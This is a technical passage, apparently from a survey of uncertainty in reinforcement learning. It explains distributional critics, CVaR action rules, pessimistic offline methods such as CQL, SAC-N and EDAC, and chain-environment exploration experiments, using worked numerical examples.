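At τ = 0.875, an estimate that is too low costs seven times as much as one that is equally far too high, so training pushes the estimate up until only an eighth of the targets exceed it. In its simplest form, each target raises an estimate by α · τ if the target is at or above it and lowers it by α · (1 − τ) if the target is below it, where α is the step size. The size of the error makes no difference. (QR-DQN itself usually smooths the loss near zero.)

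Here is the same example with four quantiles that start at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and α = 1. The agent draws a target of 10 and then one of 1.

| Quantile level τ | Start | After the target of 10 | After the target of 1 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2 | 2.125 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 4 | 4.375 | 3.75 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 6 | 6.625 | 6.25 | 10 |
| 0.875 | 8 | 8.875 | 8.75 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the two targets keep appearing equally often and that the step size shrinks. With more data, the standard deviation of these estimates grows from 2.2 to 4.5. Four ensemble members that started at these same four values would all move toward 5.5.

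Dabney, Rowland and colleagues tested whether the method learns the right distribution in a small gridworld with two rooms, wind and occasional random moves. They recorded the returns from 1,000 runs of a fixed policy and trained 32 quantiles for 10,000 episodes. The learned distribution at the starting state came close to the recorded one, so the spread can accurately describe how returns vary.

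Implicit quantile networks (IQNs), introduced in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018), take the quantile level τ as an extra input instead of using a fixed list of levels, and output the return at that level. If τ is a random number between 0 and 1, the output is a random draw from the predicted return distribution. An epistemic neural network also takes a random index as an extra input, so the two designs can look identical in a diagram. But because their training losses differ, each index of an epistemic network gives a complete guess at the average returns, while each τ in an IQN gives one quantile of the outcomes.

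### Agents that learn the spread and act on the mean

All three agents normally reduce the distribution to its mean before they act. C51 weights each atom by its probability, QR-DQN averages its quantiles, and IQN averages 32 random draws. Apart from occasional random actions, each agent then takes the action with the highest mean. Its action rule therefore does not use the spread, and the same is true of an ensemble that acts greedily.

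The spread might still matter indirectly, by changing how the mean is learned. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) tests this by giving an ordinary learner and a distributional learner identical experience and comparing their means after every update.

If a distributional critic and an ordinary critic both store their estimates in a table, their means can stay identical forever. In the three-atom example, the prediction starts at a third on each atom, with mean 5. Moving it a tenth of the way to the target gives 0.34, 0.31 and 0.35, with mean 5.05. An ordinary critic moving a tenth of the way from 5 to 5.5 also reaches 5.05. Lyle and colleagues prove this in general for atoms that cover every possible return. Identical means give identical greedy actions, so in this case learning the distribution does not change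 behaviour.

The result also holds for linear functions of fixed features if the learner represents cumulative probabilities (the chance of a return at or below each atom), the atoms are evenly spaced, and the predicted probabilities sum to 1. It can fail if the learner instead follows the gradient with respect to each atom's probability, or if the function is nonlinear, such as a neural network.

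C51's mean can differ from an ordinary critic's because C51 uses a softmax, the function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. Suppose the current probabilities on returns of 0, 5 and 10 are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the target's are 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Both distributions have a mean of 3, so an ordinary critic would not change. But a small gradient step on C51's scores raises its mean, to about 3.02 with a step size of 0.1. The mean goes back to 3 only once the whole distribution matches the target. In a deep network, the same gradients also change the features that all the actions share.

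The experiments mostly agree with the proofs. In a 12-by-12 gridworld, the table-based learner that used cumulative probabilities performed identically to ordinary Q-learning with the same random seed. On two standard control tasks with linear features, the distributional learners did worse than the ordinary one, especially with few features. Lyle and colleagues attribute the discrepancy with their theorem to starting weights that did not make the probabilities sum to 1. C51 generally did better than DQN only when a neural network learned the features.

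Their analysis leaves out quantile regression, which does not preserve means either. In the table above, the four quantiles average 5 at the start and after both updates, although the targets average 5.5. Any advantage these agents have on benchmarks does not come from using their spread to choose actions.

### Acting on the worst outcomes

A designer can make the action rule depend on more of the return distribution than its mean. The most common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction η of outcomes. With an IQN, the only change needed is to draw τ between 0 and η instead of between 0 and 1. Suppose one action always returns 5 and another returns 1 or 10 with equal chance. The gamble has the higher mean, 5.5 against 5. At η = 0.5, its CVaR is 1, so the agent takes the sure 5, as it does at any η below 0.9. Other risk-distorted policies reweight the quantiles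 differently, and some give more weight to the best outcomes.

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues tested several of these rules on six Atari games and scored them by ordinary average return. Two risk-averse rules did much better than the mean on Asterix and Assault. The stricter one, CVaR with η = 0.1, lost some performance on two other games, and a risk-seeking rule did clearly worse than the mean on three of the six. The researchers could not explain why caution helped, but suggest it may act as a heuristic for staying alive. Each rule also determined the next action in the training targets, so the experiment does not isolate how the rule affects the agent's choice of action.

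Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report a cleaner comparison in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*. They trained one agent in CARLA, a driving simulator, then ran it for 1,000 episodes with each of two rules for choosing actions. One rule used the mean return and the other used the 10% quantile, the return that the agent is predicted to fall short of one time in ten. Both rules used the same network, so the difference in driving came from the rule.

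They conclude that the quantile rule was safer on almost every measure. Dividing the distance driven by their average distance between infractions gives approximate counts:

| Infraction | Acting on the mean (99 km) | Acting on the 10% quantile (105 km) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in the opposite lane | 73 | 23 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 28 | 0 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 6 | 2 |
| Hitting a car | 64 | 150 |

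The accident totals are nearly the same, 171 and 175, so the quantile rule mainly changed the kind of accident. With it, the average impact of a collision with a car was less than half as large. The reduction in pedestrian collisions is based on eight events. These results are good evidence that using the distribution changes behaviour, but weaker evidence that it makes driving safer.

Cautious behaviour does not require a distributional critic. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) varied the risk setting of a simulated four-legged robot. Risk-seeking policies followed speed commands more closely but ended more runs early, and risk-averse ones did the opposite. Baselines with an ordinary critic and a reshaped reward showed the same pattern.

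The method remains in use. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR, here the average of the highest costs, to a predicted cost distribution, and *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) builds on IQN. This kind of caution is a response to gambles whose odds are known. An agent that follows CVaR will still avoid the coin flip after a million flips, when it has nothing left to learn about the coin.

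### Why sampling returns is not Thompson sampling

An agent can choose very badly if it uses a return distribution for Thompson sampling, drawing one return per action and taking the action with the highest draw. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove this in an appendix to their paper on prior functions. In their Lemma 5, the agent already knows everything about two actions. The noisy action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the steady action always gives 1 − ε, where ε is between 0 and ½.

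Correct Thompson sampling draws from the agent's beliefs about the averages. The agent is certain that they are 0.5 and 1 − ε, so it always takes the steady action and loses nothing. An agent that samples from the return distributions draws a 1 for the noisy action half the time, and a 1 beats 1 − ε. It therefore takes the worse action on half of all steps and loses ½ − ε each time, for an expected regret over T steps of

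½ · (½ − ε) · T

With ε = 0.1, the steady action gives a reward of 0.9 and the agent loses 0.2 per step on average, or 200 over 1,000 steps. The loss continues at this rate because more data cannot narrow a distribution that is already correct.

The spread can also be too small. If an agent has tried an action only once and the episode then ended, training moves all the quantiles toward the one return the agent received, so the critic predicts almost no variation.

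Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer point out that the reverse substitution, using an ensemble's disagreement to measure risk, can be just as harmful. If the ensemble's members all estimate an average return of 5, their agreement does not show whether the action sometimes ends in disaster, which matters for an agent that is meant to avoid risk.

### Exploration bonuses that decay

Lemma 5 concerns a critic that has finished learning, but Mavrin and colleagues argue that the spread contains something more useful earlier in training. In the quantile table, the starting values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have nothing to do with the environment. If every target were 5, the quantiles would close in on 5, and all of the initial spread would have been estimation error. If the targets were 1 and 10, the spread would grow instead. Partway through training, the spread is a mixture of error and real randomness, and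 no one can tell from the quantiles alone how much is error.

As with the two slot machines described earlier, a constant bonus keeps drawing the agent to noisier options once the estimation error has gone. Mavrin and colleagues show this with ten machines, of which the best has payouts with a standard deviation of 1 and the others have payouts with a standard deviation of 5. Their remedy is to shrink the weight on the bonus over time:

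score = mean + cₜ · σ₊, with cₜ = c · √(log t / t)

Here t is the number of steps so far, c is a constant, and σ₊ measures the spread of the upper half of the quantiles around the median. The bonus uses the upper half because an optimistic agent should care about how good an action might be. The decaying bonus did far better than the constant one on the ten machines. In the Atari game Venture, a constant weight also made performance much worse.

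This formula is close to a sound idea. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual outcomes divided by the square root of the number of observations. Return spread is therefore one ingredient of epistemic uncertainty, and for a slot machine, dividing an action's return spread by the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action would give a reasonable estimate. The formula instead reduces the bonus according to the total number of training steps. With c = 50, the value used on Atari, the weight is about 4.2 at step 1,000 and 0.06 at step ten million. A state that the agent first reaches at step ten million gets almost no bonus, however little the agent knows about it. The decay limits the damage from aleatoric noise but doesn't separate it from ignorance, so at any given step the noisier of two actions still gets the larger bonus, even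 if the agent has tried it far more often.

Better estimates of the spread seem to help. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the decaying rule but estimates the quantiles more accurately, and reports more efficient exploration than the original. More accurate quantiles also change the means, though, so the improvement may not come entirely from the bonus.

*Pitfall of Optimism* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2023) argues against optimism because an agent that always favours high variance collects a biased sample of experience, which can slow or prevent convergence. The paper's agent randomises its attitude to risk, so it does not consistently favour or avoid noisy actions, and its objective is still the average return. This removes the one-sided bias, but the variation in behaviour still comes from the return distribution. If an untested action has a narrow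 predicted distribution, every attitude to risk gives it nearly the same value, and the agent has no particular reason to try it.

### Quantiles of a belief

Nothing about quantile regression restricts it to returns. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use it to learn a distribution over the average return, which is what Thompson sampling needs. Their agent is unsure how its environment works, so it treats the transition probabilities P as random, with a distribution that narrows as data accumulate. Each possible P gives one value for each state, and the spread of those values is epistemic. For a policy that takes action a in state s, the equation is

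V(s) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, so chance outcomes average out and only the uncertainty about P remains. Suppose an action returns 10 with probability X and 0 otherwise, and the agent considers 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 equally likely values of X. The return is 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5. The possible averages are 4, 5 and 6, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A distributional critic fits its quantiles to 0 and 10, while a value-distributional critic fits them to 4, 5 and 6.

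Luis and colleagues combine their algorithm, Epistemic Quantile-Regression (EQR), with soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous control. The actor can maximise any smooth function of the learned distribution over values, including its mean or its CVaR. Maximising the CVaR of values makes the agent avoid actions that would be poor on average if its more pessimistic beliefs were true. More data can remove this kind of caution, unlike the caution about bad luck that comes from maximising the CVaR of returns.

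The theory behind EQR requires that what the agent learns about one state and action carries no information about any other, and that no state occurs twice in an episode. To see why the second condition matters, suppose an action gives a reward of 1, then leads back to the same state with probability X and otherwise ends the episode. If X is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 and there is no discounting, the value is 1.67 or 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Because the next state is the same state, its value is high whenever X is high. A calculation that treats the two as independent gives a standard deviation of only 0.23. Most control tasks allow an agent to return to a state, so for them the equation is an approximation.

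In tasks with continuous states, EQR also needs a substitute for the exact distribution over P. Luis and colleagues use an ensemble of neural networks that predict what happens next, so the quantiles can measure the agent's ignorance only as well as the disagreement among those networks does.

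## How pessimism is built into values, and what is proved about it

An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot try an action to check whether its value is too high, so designers build pessimism into the values. Some subtract an estimate of uncertainty, while others use a different penalty that lowers the value of actions that are rare in the dataset.

### Why offline values come out too high

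*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the temporal-difference target. The critic trains only on actions in the dataset, but the target uses the value of the action the current policy would take next. If the dataset lacks that action, its value is extrapolated from other actions. Because the policy learns to choose actions with high values, it tends to choose those whose extrapolated values are too high. States cause less trouble during training because every next state in a target comes from the dataset, but the trained agent can still reach unfamiliar ones.

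Suppose the dataset contains one state and one action, which gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. With γ = 0.9, the action's true value is 10. If the network's estimate for a second, unrecorded action is always 1 higher than its estimate Q for the recorded one, the policy picks the second action. The target for the recorded action is then 1 + 0.9 × (Q + 1), and Q settles at 19. An error of 1 on the unrecorded action has produced an error of 9 on the recorded one. If the estimate for the second action is instead 20% higher, the target is 1 + 1.08Q and the values grow without limit. More data of the same kind would not help in either case.

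Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove an inequality that explains why overestimates do more damage than underestimates. Let f(x) be the true value of an option and f̂(x) its estimate. Let x\* be the best option and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then

f(x\*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of { [f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)]

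The minimum is small if at least one good policy has a reasonable estimate. The maximum is the largest overestimate of any policy, so it is small only if the agent overrates no policy by much. Recordings of a good driver can make the minimum small, but they contain little information about the many bad ways to drive. Buckman and colleagues argue that in most real tasks, bad policies far outnumber good ones and the data cover few of the bad ones, so the agent will probably overrate a bad policy and choose it.

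### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, describe the same problem as a spurious correlation, which arises because the agent's choice and the errors in its estimates come from the same data. They illustrate it with a problem that has only one state. For example, one good action might have an average reward of 1 and appear 100 times in the data, while 100 bad actions each have an average reward of 0 and appear once. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate among the bad actions is about 2.5, so a greedy agent almost certainly picks a bad action, even with ten thousand more observations of the good one.

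Their remedy, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step of an episode:

1. For every state and action, estimate from the data the reward plus the value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a).
3. Clip the result to lie between 0 and the largest reward still obtainable.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when processing the step before.

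The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, it exceeds the error in step 1 for every state and action at once. In the example with 101 actions, a penalty of 3.9/√n does this with about 99% probability, where n is the number of times the action was observed. The good action then scores about 0.6 and the best-looking bad action about −1.4 (without clipping), so the agent chooses the good action.

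Jin and colleagues prove that, whenever the penalty does exceed the errors,

loss ≤ 2 · Σ E[Γ(s, a)]

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode and the expectation follows the path of the best policy. The argument is short when there is only one state. The true value of the chosen action is at least its penalised estimate. That is at least the penalised estimate of the best action, because the agent chose the highest. And the penalised estimate of the best action is at most two penalties below its true value: one for the possible error and one for the subtraction. In the example, the agent therefore loses at most 2 × 3.9/√100 = 0.78. The much larger penalties on the other 100 actions do not enter the bound.

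This is why the data need to cover only one good policy. The agent does not need accurate value estimates for the alternatives, as long as the penalty keeps it from overestimating them. If the data cover no good policy, the bound is large and the agent may learn a mediocre policy. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the agent avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value is high.

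The result requires a valid penalty. Jin and colleagues construct one for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features. If every pair of state and action has its own feature, the penalty reduces to β/√(n + 1), where β is a constant from the theory and n is the number of times the pair appears in the data. This is an exploration bonus with its sign reversed, and it shrinks as n grows, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. If the data cover the best policy's path, the loss falls in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes. There is no comparable formula with a guarantee for deep networks.

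Even a well-founded penalty can depend on randomness in the world. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a sharper version, whose main part is proportional to

√( variance of (reward + next value) / n )

If two actions have equally many observations, the one with noisier outcomes gets the larger penalty, because noise makes an average harder to estimate. Unlike a distributional critic's spread, the penalty still goes to zero with enough data. A cruder penalty, H/√n for episodes of H steps, ignores the variance and is often far too large. If H is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, it is ten times the main part of the variance-based penalty, before constants and logarithms.

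### Does the theory single out pessimism?

Jin and colleagues also prove that their method is minimax optimal for linear problems, up to factors of d and H. This means that no method has a much smaller loss on its worst problem. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, object that optimism can pass the same test. They study problems with one state and k actions, and agents that choose the action with the highest

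average reward in the data + α/√n

A negative α makes the agent pessimistic, zero makes it greedy and a positive α makes it optimistic. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for every α in a range centered on zero, the worst-case loss is within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable. The worst case depends on the action with the fewest observations. If the data contain that action only once, it could plausibly be the best or the worst, so any rule can make a large mistake.

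Pessimism also does badly on some problems. If the data contain 100 observations of a bad action and one of a good action, a pessimistic rule picks the bad action and an optimistic rule picks the good one. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can come close to the best achievable loss on every individual problem. Any rule that does well on one problem does worse on another by an arbitrarily large factor.

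The same paper defends pessimism on two grounds. One is that the problems that favour it are more common. A pessimistic agent does well if the data contain many observations of at least one good action, whereas an optimistic agent needs many observations of *all* the actions worse than some good one. Suppose the data cover five randomly chosen actions well and the other five barely. Pessimism has the smaller bound on its loss in at least 251 of the 252 possible cases. With only two actions, the guarantee drops to half the cases. These figures compare bounds rather than actual losses, but the simulations show the same pattern. Real datasets may well favour pessimism more than a random choice of actions would, since people who record data usually have some competence at the task.

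The other reply is to measure each loss differently, relative to how hard it is to estimate the value of the best action. On that measure, a pessimistic agent is always within a logarithmic factor of the benchmark, while greedy and optimistic agents can be arbitrarily worse. This matches the bound of Jin and colleagues, in which the loss depends only on the penalty along the best policy's path. The result explains when pessimism helps, but someone who doesn't already care about this measure need not adopt it.

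### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, lowers values without estimating their errors. Its simplest loss adds one term to the usual squared error:

loss = α · E_μ[Q(s, a)] + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

Here μ is a distribution over actions, normally the learned policy, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. The added term lowers the values of actions that are likely under μ, while the squared error pulls the values of recorded actions back toward their targets.

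If the critic stores its values in a table, one can find the minimum by hand. Let π_β(a) be the share of action a among the recorded actions in a state. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(a) to zero gives

α · μ(a) + π_β(a) · (Q(a) − target) = 0

Q(a) = target − α · μ(a)/π_β(a)

Repeating the update carries these reductions back to earlier states. By Theorem 3.1 in the paper, the learned Q-value is with high probability no higher than the true one for every action in every recorded state, provided α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. The theorem requires the data to contain every action μ might take. If an action had no data, the squared error would never pull its value back up, and the value would keep falling.

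A bound on every single action is more than the agent needs, and it makes the values very low. Kumar and colleagues therefore also push values up on the recorded actions:

loss = α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

The same calculation now gives

Q(a) = target − α · (μ(a)/π_β(a) − 1)

An action that μ takes less often than the data do now gets a value *above* its target, so the Q-values are no longer lower bounds for individual actions. Theorem 3.2 covers the policy's average value instead. If μ is the policy π, and α is again large enough, that average is no higher than the true value. Ignoring later states, the average reduction is

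α · Σ π(a) · (π(a)/π_β(a) − 1)

The sum is zero when the learned policy matches the data and positive otherwise.

In practice, the policy changes throughout training. Kumar and colleagues let μ be the distribution that makes the penalty largest, with a bonus for spreading its probability over many actions. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q), and the penalty becomes

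α · ( log Σ exp Q(s, a) − E_data[Q(s, a)] )

The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. For two actions with values 5 and 8, it is 8.05. If 90% of the recorded actions are the first and 10% are the second, their average value is 5.3, and the expression in brackets is 8.05 − 5.3 = 2.75. A training step then lowers the 8 and raises the 5. The proof of a lower bound for this variant (Theorem 3.3) also assumes that the policy changes slowly.

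### A penalty for departing from the data

None of these losses contains an estimate of uncertainty. A worked consequence of Theorem 3.2 makes this concrete. Take one state in which the data policy chooses a common action with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1, while the learned policy does the reverse:

| | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the data | 0.9 | 0.1 |
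| Share under the learned policy | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ratio minus one | −0.89 | 8 |
| Change in value | +0.89α | −8α |

The average reduction under the learned policy is 0.9 × 8α − 0.1 × 0.89α, or about 7.1α. If the data contain 100 visits to the state, the rare action appears 10 times. With 100,000 visits it appears 10,000 times and the agent can estimate its value far more accurately, but the multiplier on α is still 7.1.

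The number of observations affects the theorem only through a separate term for sampling error. That term is about 32 times smaller in the larger dataset, so a much smaller α would be enough for the guarantee. The loss doesn't adjust α for this. A designer could lower it for a large dataset, but the same α applies to every state, including those with only a few visits.

The penalty on an action can also change without any change in the data on that action. Suppose the data for a state contain only 100 observations of one action, and the learned policy always takes that action. The factor is zero. If someone adds 900 observations of other actions in that state, the first action's share falls to 0.1 and the factor rises to 9. A penalty based on the action's count would stay the same, because there are still 100 observations of it.

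The log-sum-exp penalty equals the standard loss for training a policy with probabilities proportional to exp(Q) to imitate the recorded actions. In the example with values of 5 and 8, such a policy gives the common action a probability of 0.05, and its imitation loss is 2.75, the same number as before. CQL's pessimism therefore comes largely from favoring imitation, which lowers the values of actions because they are unfamiliar, whether or not their estimates are poor.

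Buckman and colleagues call methods of this kind proximal, and prove that they are a special case of uncertainty-aware pessimism in which the assumed error of every action is the largest possible, regardless of the data. The penalty therefore remains even when the agent has nothing left to learn. By Theorem 3.5 of Kumar and colleagues, CQL's solution maximises the return estimated from the data minus a multiple of the sum above. Suppose a one-step problem has unlimited data, and the common action gives a reward of 5 and the rare one a reward of 6. With α = 1, the resulting policy takes the better action only 14.5% of the time. It takes that action every time only if α is 0.05 or less.

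Kumar and colleagues chose this design because earlier offline methods that relied on uncertainty estimates generally performed poorly. They attribute this to the high accuracy such estimates need. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues thought no non-trivial uncertainty function was yet available for neural networks, but they expected proximal methods to become obsolete once one was.

### The lowest of N critics

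An and colleagues went back to uncertainty with SAC-N, the version of soft actor-critic mentioned earlier that relies on the lowest of N critics. They explain the effect of taking the minimum by treating the critics' values as random draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The expected minimum is then approximately

m − Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ) · σ

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations and π is the number 3.14…, not the policy. For N = 2, 10 and 500, the formula gives penalties of about 0.6, 1.56 and 3.0 standard deviations.

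The size of the ensemble therefore sets the strength of the pessimism, but adding critics is an inefficient way to increase it. Going from 10 critics to 500 roughly doubles the penalty but requires fifty times as many networks. Subtracting a chosen multiple of the standard deviation would give the same penalty with only 10 critics.

An and colleagues interpret σ as epistemic uncertainty because the critics' estimates are close together for recorded actions and differ for others. But the estimates can be as close for an action that appears once as for one that appears a thousand times, just as networks can all fit a single coin flip. The penalty is therefore better at separating recorded actions from unrecorded ones than at separating plentiful data from scarce data.

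On one of the robot tasks, SAC-N needed 500 critics to learn stably. An and colleagues found that the critics' gradients, the directions in which a change of action would raise each critic's value most, had become too similar. Near a recorded action a, where all critics agree, the value of a slightly different action is approximately

Qⱼ(a + kw) ≈ Q(a) + k · (w · ∇Qⱼ)

where w is the direction of the change, k is its size and ∇Qⱼ is the gradient of critic j. All the disagreement about the new action comes from the gradients. Suppose an action has two components and two critics have gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). If the second component increases by 0.5, one critic's value rises by 0.4 and the other's falls by 0.4, so there is a penalty. If the first component increases by 0.5, both values rise by 0.3. Nothing in the data need support that rise, but the critics agree on it, and the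 actor follows it with no penalty at all.

Their improved method, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), adds a term to the loss that penalises similarity between gradients. For each pair of critics it computes the cosine of the angle between their gradients at recorded actions, and training reduces the sum. Ideally, the critics would disagree in every direction, which means maximising the smallest eigenvalue of the gradients' variance matrix. That is costly to compute, so EDAC increases the sum of the eigenvalues instead. For gradients of length 1 that sum equals

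1 − ‖average gradient‖²

The shortcut can give the best possible score even when the critics agree completely about some directions. For example, if two critics' gradients point straight up and two point straight down, their average is zero, which gives the best score, but all four critics agree completely about moving left or right.

EDAC can work with about a tenth as many critics, but their disagreement around a recorded action no longer comes only from the random starting weights. The loss directly increases it, whether the action has one observation or a thousand. Since the disagreement also grows in proportion to k, the penalty begins to resemble a measure of distance from the data.

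### Shared targets can turn a penalty into a bonus

SAC-N computes one pessimistic target and trains all its critics toward it. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, prove that sharing pessimistic targets can have the opposite of the intended effect. They compare it with independent targets, in which each critic uses its own value of the next state and the agent subtracts the standard deviation only after training. Their Theorem 3.1 covers infinitely wide networks, a fixed policy and a penalty of one standard deviation. After many updates, the penalties approach

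independent: √( average of (B · δᵢ)² )

shared: B · √( average of δᵢ² )

with B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

Here δᵢ is what remains of critic i's random starting values after it has fitted the data. The matrix C describes how changing a target at a recorded action changes the network's predictions at the next actions. Its entries can be negative because lowering a target at a recorded action can raise the prediction at a next action.

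Suppose γ is 0.9 and the critics' remaining disagreement has a standard deviation of 1 at next action Y and 0.1 at next action X. With shared targets, pessimism lowers the value of Y by 1, which lowers the target of the recorded step before Y by 0.9. If this causes the network to raise its prediction for X by half that amount, X gains 0.45. The penalty at X is only 0.1, so X ends up with a net bonus of 0.35. With independent targets, the agent subtracts a standard deviation at the end, which is about 0.46 at X if the disagreements at X and Y are uncorrelated. This subtraction cannot produce a bonus because a standard deviation is never negative.

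Ghasemipour and colleagues checked that this can happen outside the infinite limit by running 1,000 simulations with linear critics and random datasets of 25 transitions. They discarded the runs in which the values might diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs (at least 22%), one or more next actions received a bonus. This percentage does not indicate how often the problem occurs in practice, because one affected action was enough for a run to count and the data had no realistic structure.

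The guarantee for independent targets is only that the pessimistic value is no higher than the critics' average, which could itself be far above the true value. The theorem concerns subtracting a standard deviation, but SAC-N takes a minimum, so the formula does not apply exactly to SAC-N.

Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), uses independent targets. The actor maximises the critics' mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. For some datasets they also add a penalty like CQL's, because an ensemble trained only on expert behaviour has little data from which to estimate the value of other behaviour.

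### The worst case for a whole policy

SAC-N takes the minimum over its critics separately for each action, which can produce a set of values that matches no single critic. Suppose one critic assigns two actions values of 10 and 0, and another assigns them 0 and 10. A policy that chooses between them by a coin flip is worth 5 under either critic, but SAC-N values it at 0 because each action's minimum is 0.

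Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, generalise SAC-N to avoid this. Their method, epistemic robust soft actor-critic (ERSAC), is for problems with a finite list of actions. It treats the values of all the actions in a state as one vector q and defines a set U(s) of plausible vectors. Leaving out a term that rewards varied behaviour, the value of a state is

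min over q in U(s) of Σ π(a) · q(a)

The designer chooses the shape of the set:

- A box allows each action's value to vary independently between the lowest and highest critic. Chenreddy and Delage prove that this gives SAC-N.
- A convex hull contains only the critics' vectors and weighted averages of them. The worst case is then the single critic that rates the whole policy lowest, and the coin-flip policy is worth 5.
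- An ellipsoid uses the critics' means and covariances. The worst case is the policy's mean value minus a multiple of the standard deviation of that value across critics.

With the hull or the ellipsoid, an agent can reduce its penalty by mixing actions on which the critics disagree in opposite directions. In the example, always taking the first action has a worst-case value of 0, while choosing by coin flip has a worst-case value of 5. Buckman and colleagues had already noticed that the best policy under pessimistic methods generally is often random.

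Chenreddy and Delage criticise ensembles for mixing epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, but using a different uncertainty set does not by itself separate the two, because it changes how the agent uses the critics' disagreement and not the source of that disagreement. Their method, ERSAC, also trains every sampled value function toward the same pessimistic target. They acknowledge that without some form of regularisation the samples can all collapse to the same values, which would leave no uncertainty.

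One version of ERSAC replaces the ensemble with an epistemic neural network, which produces the mean and covariance of the values directly. This version includes a fixed random prior function and adds noise to the targets. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer needed both for exact sampling in the linear case, but that guarantee does not apply to ERSAC, whose targets come from its own pessimistic estimates.

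## Controlled tests of exploration in small environments

The proofs for ensembles and for pessimism do not cover the deep networks that researchers train in practice, so researchers need experiments to find out whether uncertainty estimates change what agents built on these networks do. Small artificial environments suit such experiments because the researcher knows the best policy in advance and can change one part of an agent while keeping the rest the same.

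### One network, four action rules

Osband, Blundell and colleagues used a chain of N states. The agent starts in the second state from the left and can move left or right. The left end gives a small reward and the right end a much larger one. An episode lasts N + 9 steps, and the highest possible total reward is 10.

The researchers used the same network architecture with four action rules:

- Bootstrapped DQN draws one head and follows it for the whole episode.
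- The "Thompson" version draws a new head at every step.
- The ensemble version takes the action that most heads vote for.
- The ε-greedy version follows a single value estimate and sometimes acts at random.

Each agent had 2,000 episodes per chain length, and the reported learning time is the median over three seeds (separate runs with different random numbers). An agent had learned a chain once it had completed 100 episodes with the maximum reward. For comparison, the expected learning time of any agent without deep exploration is at least

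99 + 2^(N − 11)

episodes. This comes to 611 for 20 states and 2,147 for 22, which is already more than the agents were allowed.

Only bootstrapped DQN handled long chains. To see why the rule for choosing actions matters so much, suppose the reward is twenty moves to the right, the agent has time for only twenty moves, and three of its ten heads favour going right in every state. An agent that follows one randomly chosen head for the whole episode reaches the reward in three episodes out of ten on average. An agent that draws a new head at every step reaches it with probability 0.3²⁰, or about 3 in 100 billion. An agent that follows the majority vote never goes right. The heads disagree by the same amount in all three cases, so an uncertainty estimate can be useless for exploration if the agent chooses actions by the wrong rule.

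This is good evidence that the action rule has a causal effect, but "right" is the correct action in every state of the chain. A network whose random starting weights happen to favour "right" everywhere therefore already has the best policy. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues later pointed out that such a network can succeed in a grid version of the problem without learning anything. An agent that keeps one head for an episode would benefit from this luck, but one that switches heads at every step usually would not. Osband, Blundell and colleagues considered such a starting network exponentially unlikely on long chains. That would be true if the network's initial action choices in different states were independent, but they are not, because networks generalise across states.

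The state encoding also encouraged generalisation. In the main experiments, state 3 of a five-state chain was represented as (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), so neighbouring states looked similar. With a one-hot encoding (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), bootstrapped DQN still usually learned, but two of ten seeds failed to do so within 2,000 episodes.

In a harder version of the chain, moving left always works, but moving right works only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. Episodes last 15 steps, and the best policy is still to head right. Over 2,000 episodes and ten seeds, bootstrapped DQN had about the same regret as PSRL, which samples a complete model of the environment from a posterior distribution before each episode. Bootstrapped DQN did much better than UCRL2, which acts on the most optimistic model that the data allow. Both PSRL and UCRL2 used an exact table of the states, which bootstrapped DQN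 did not have.

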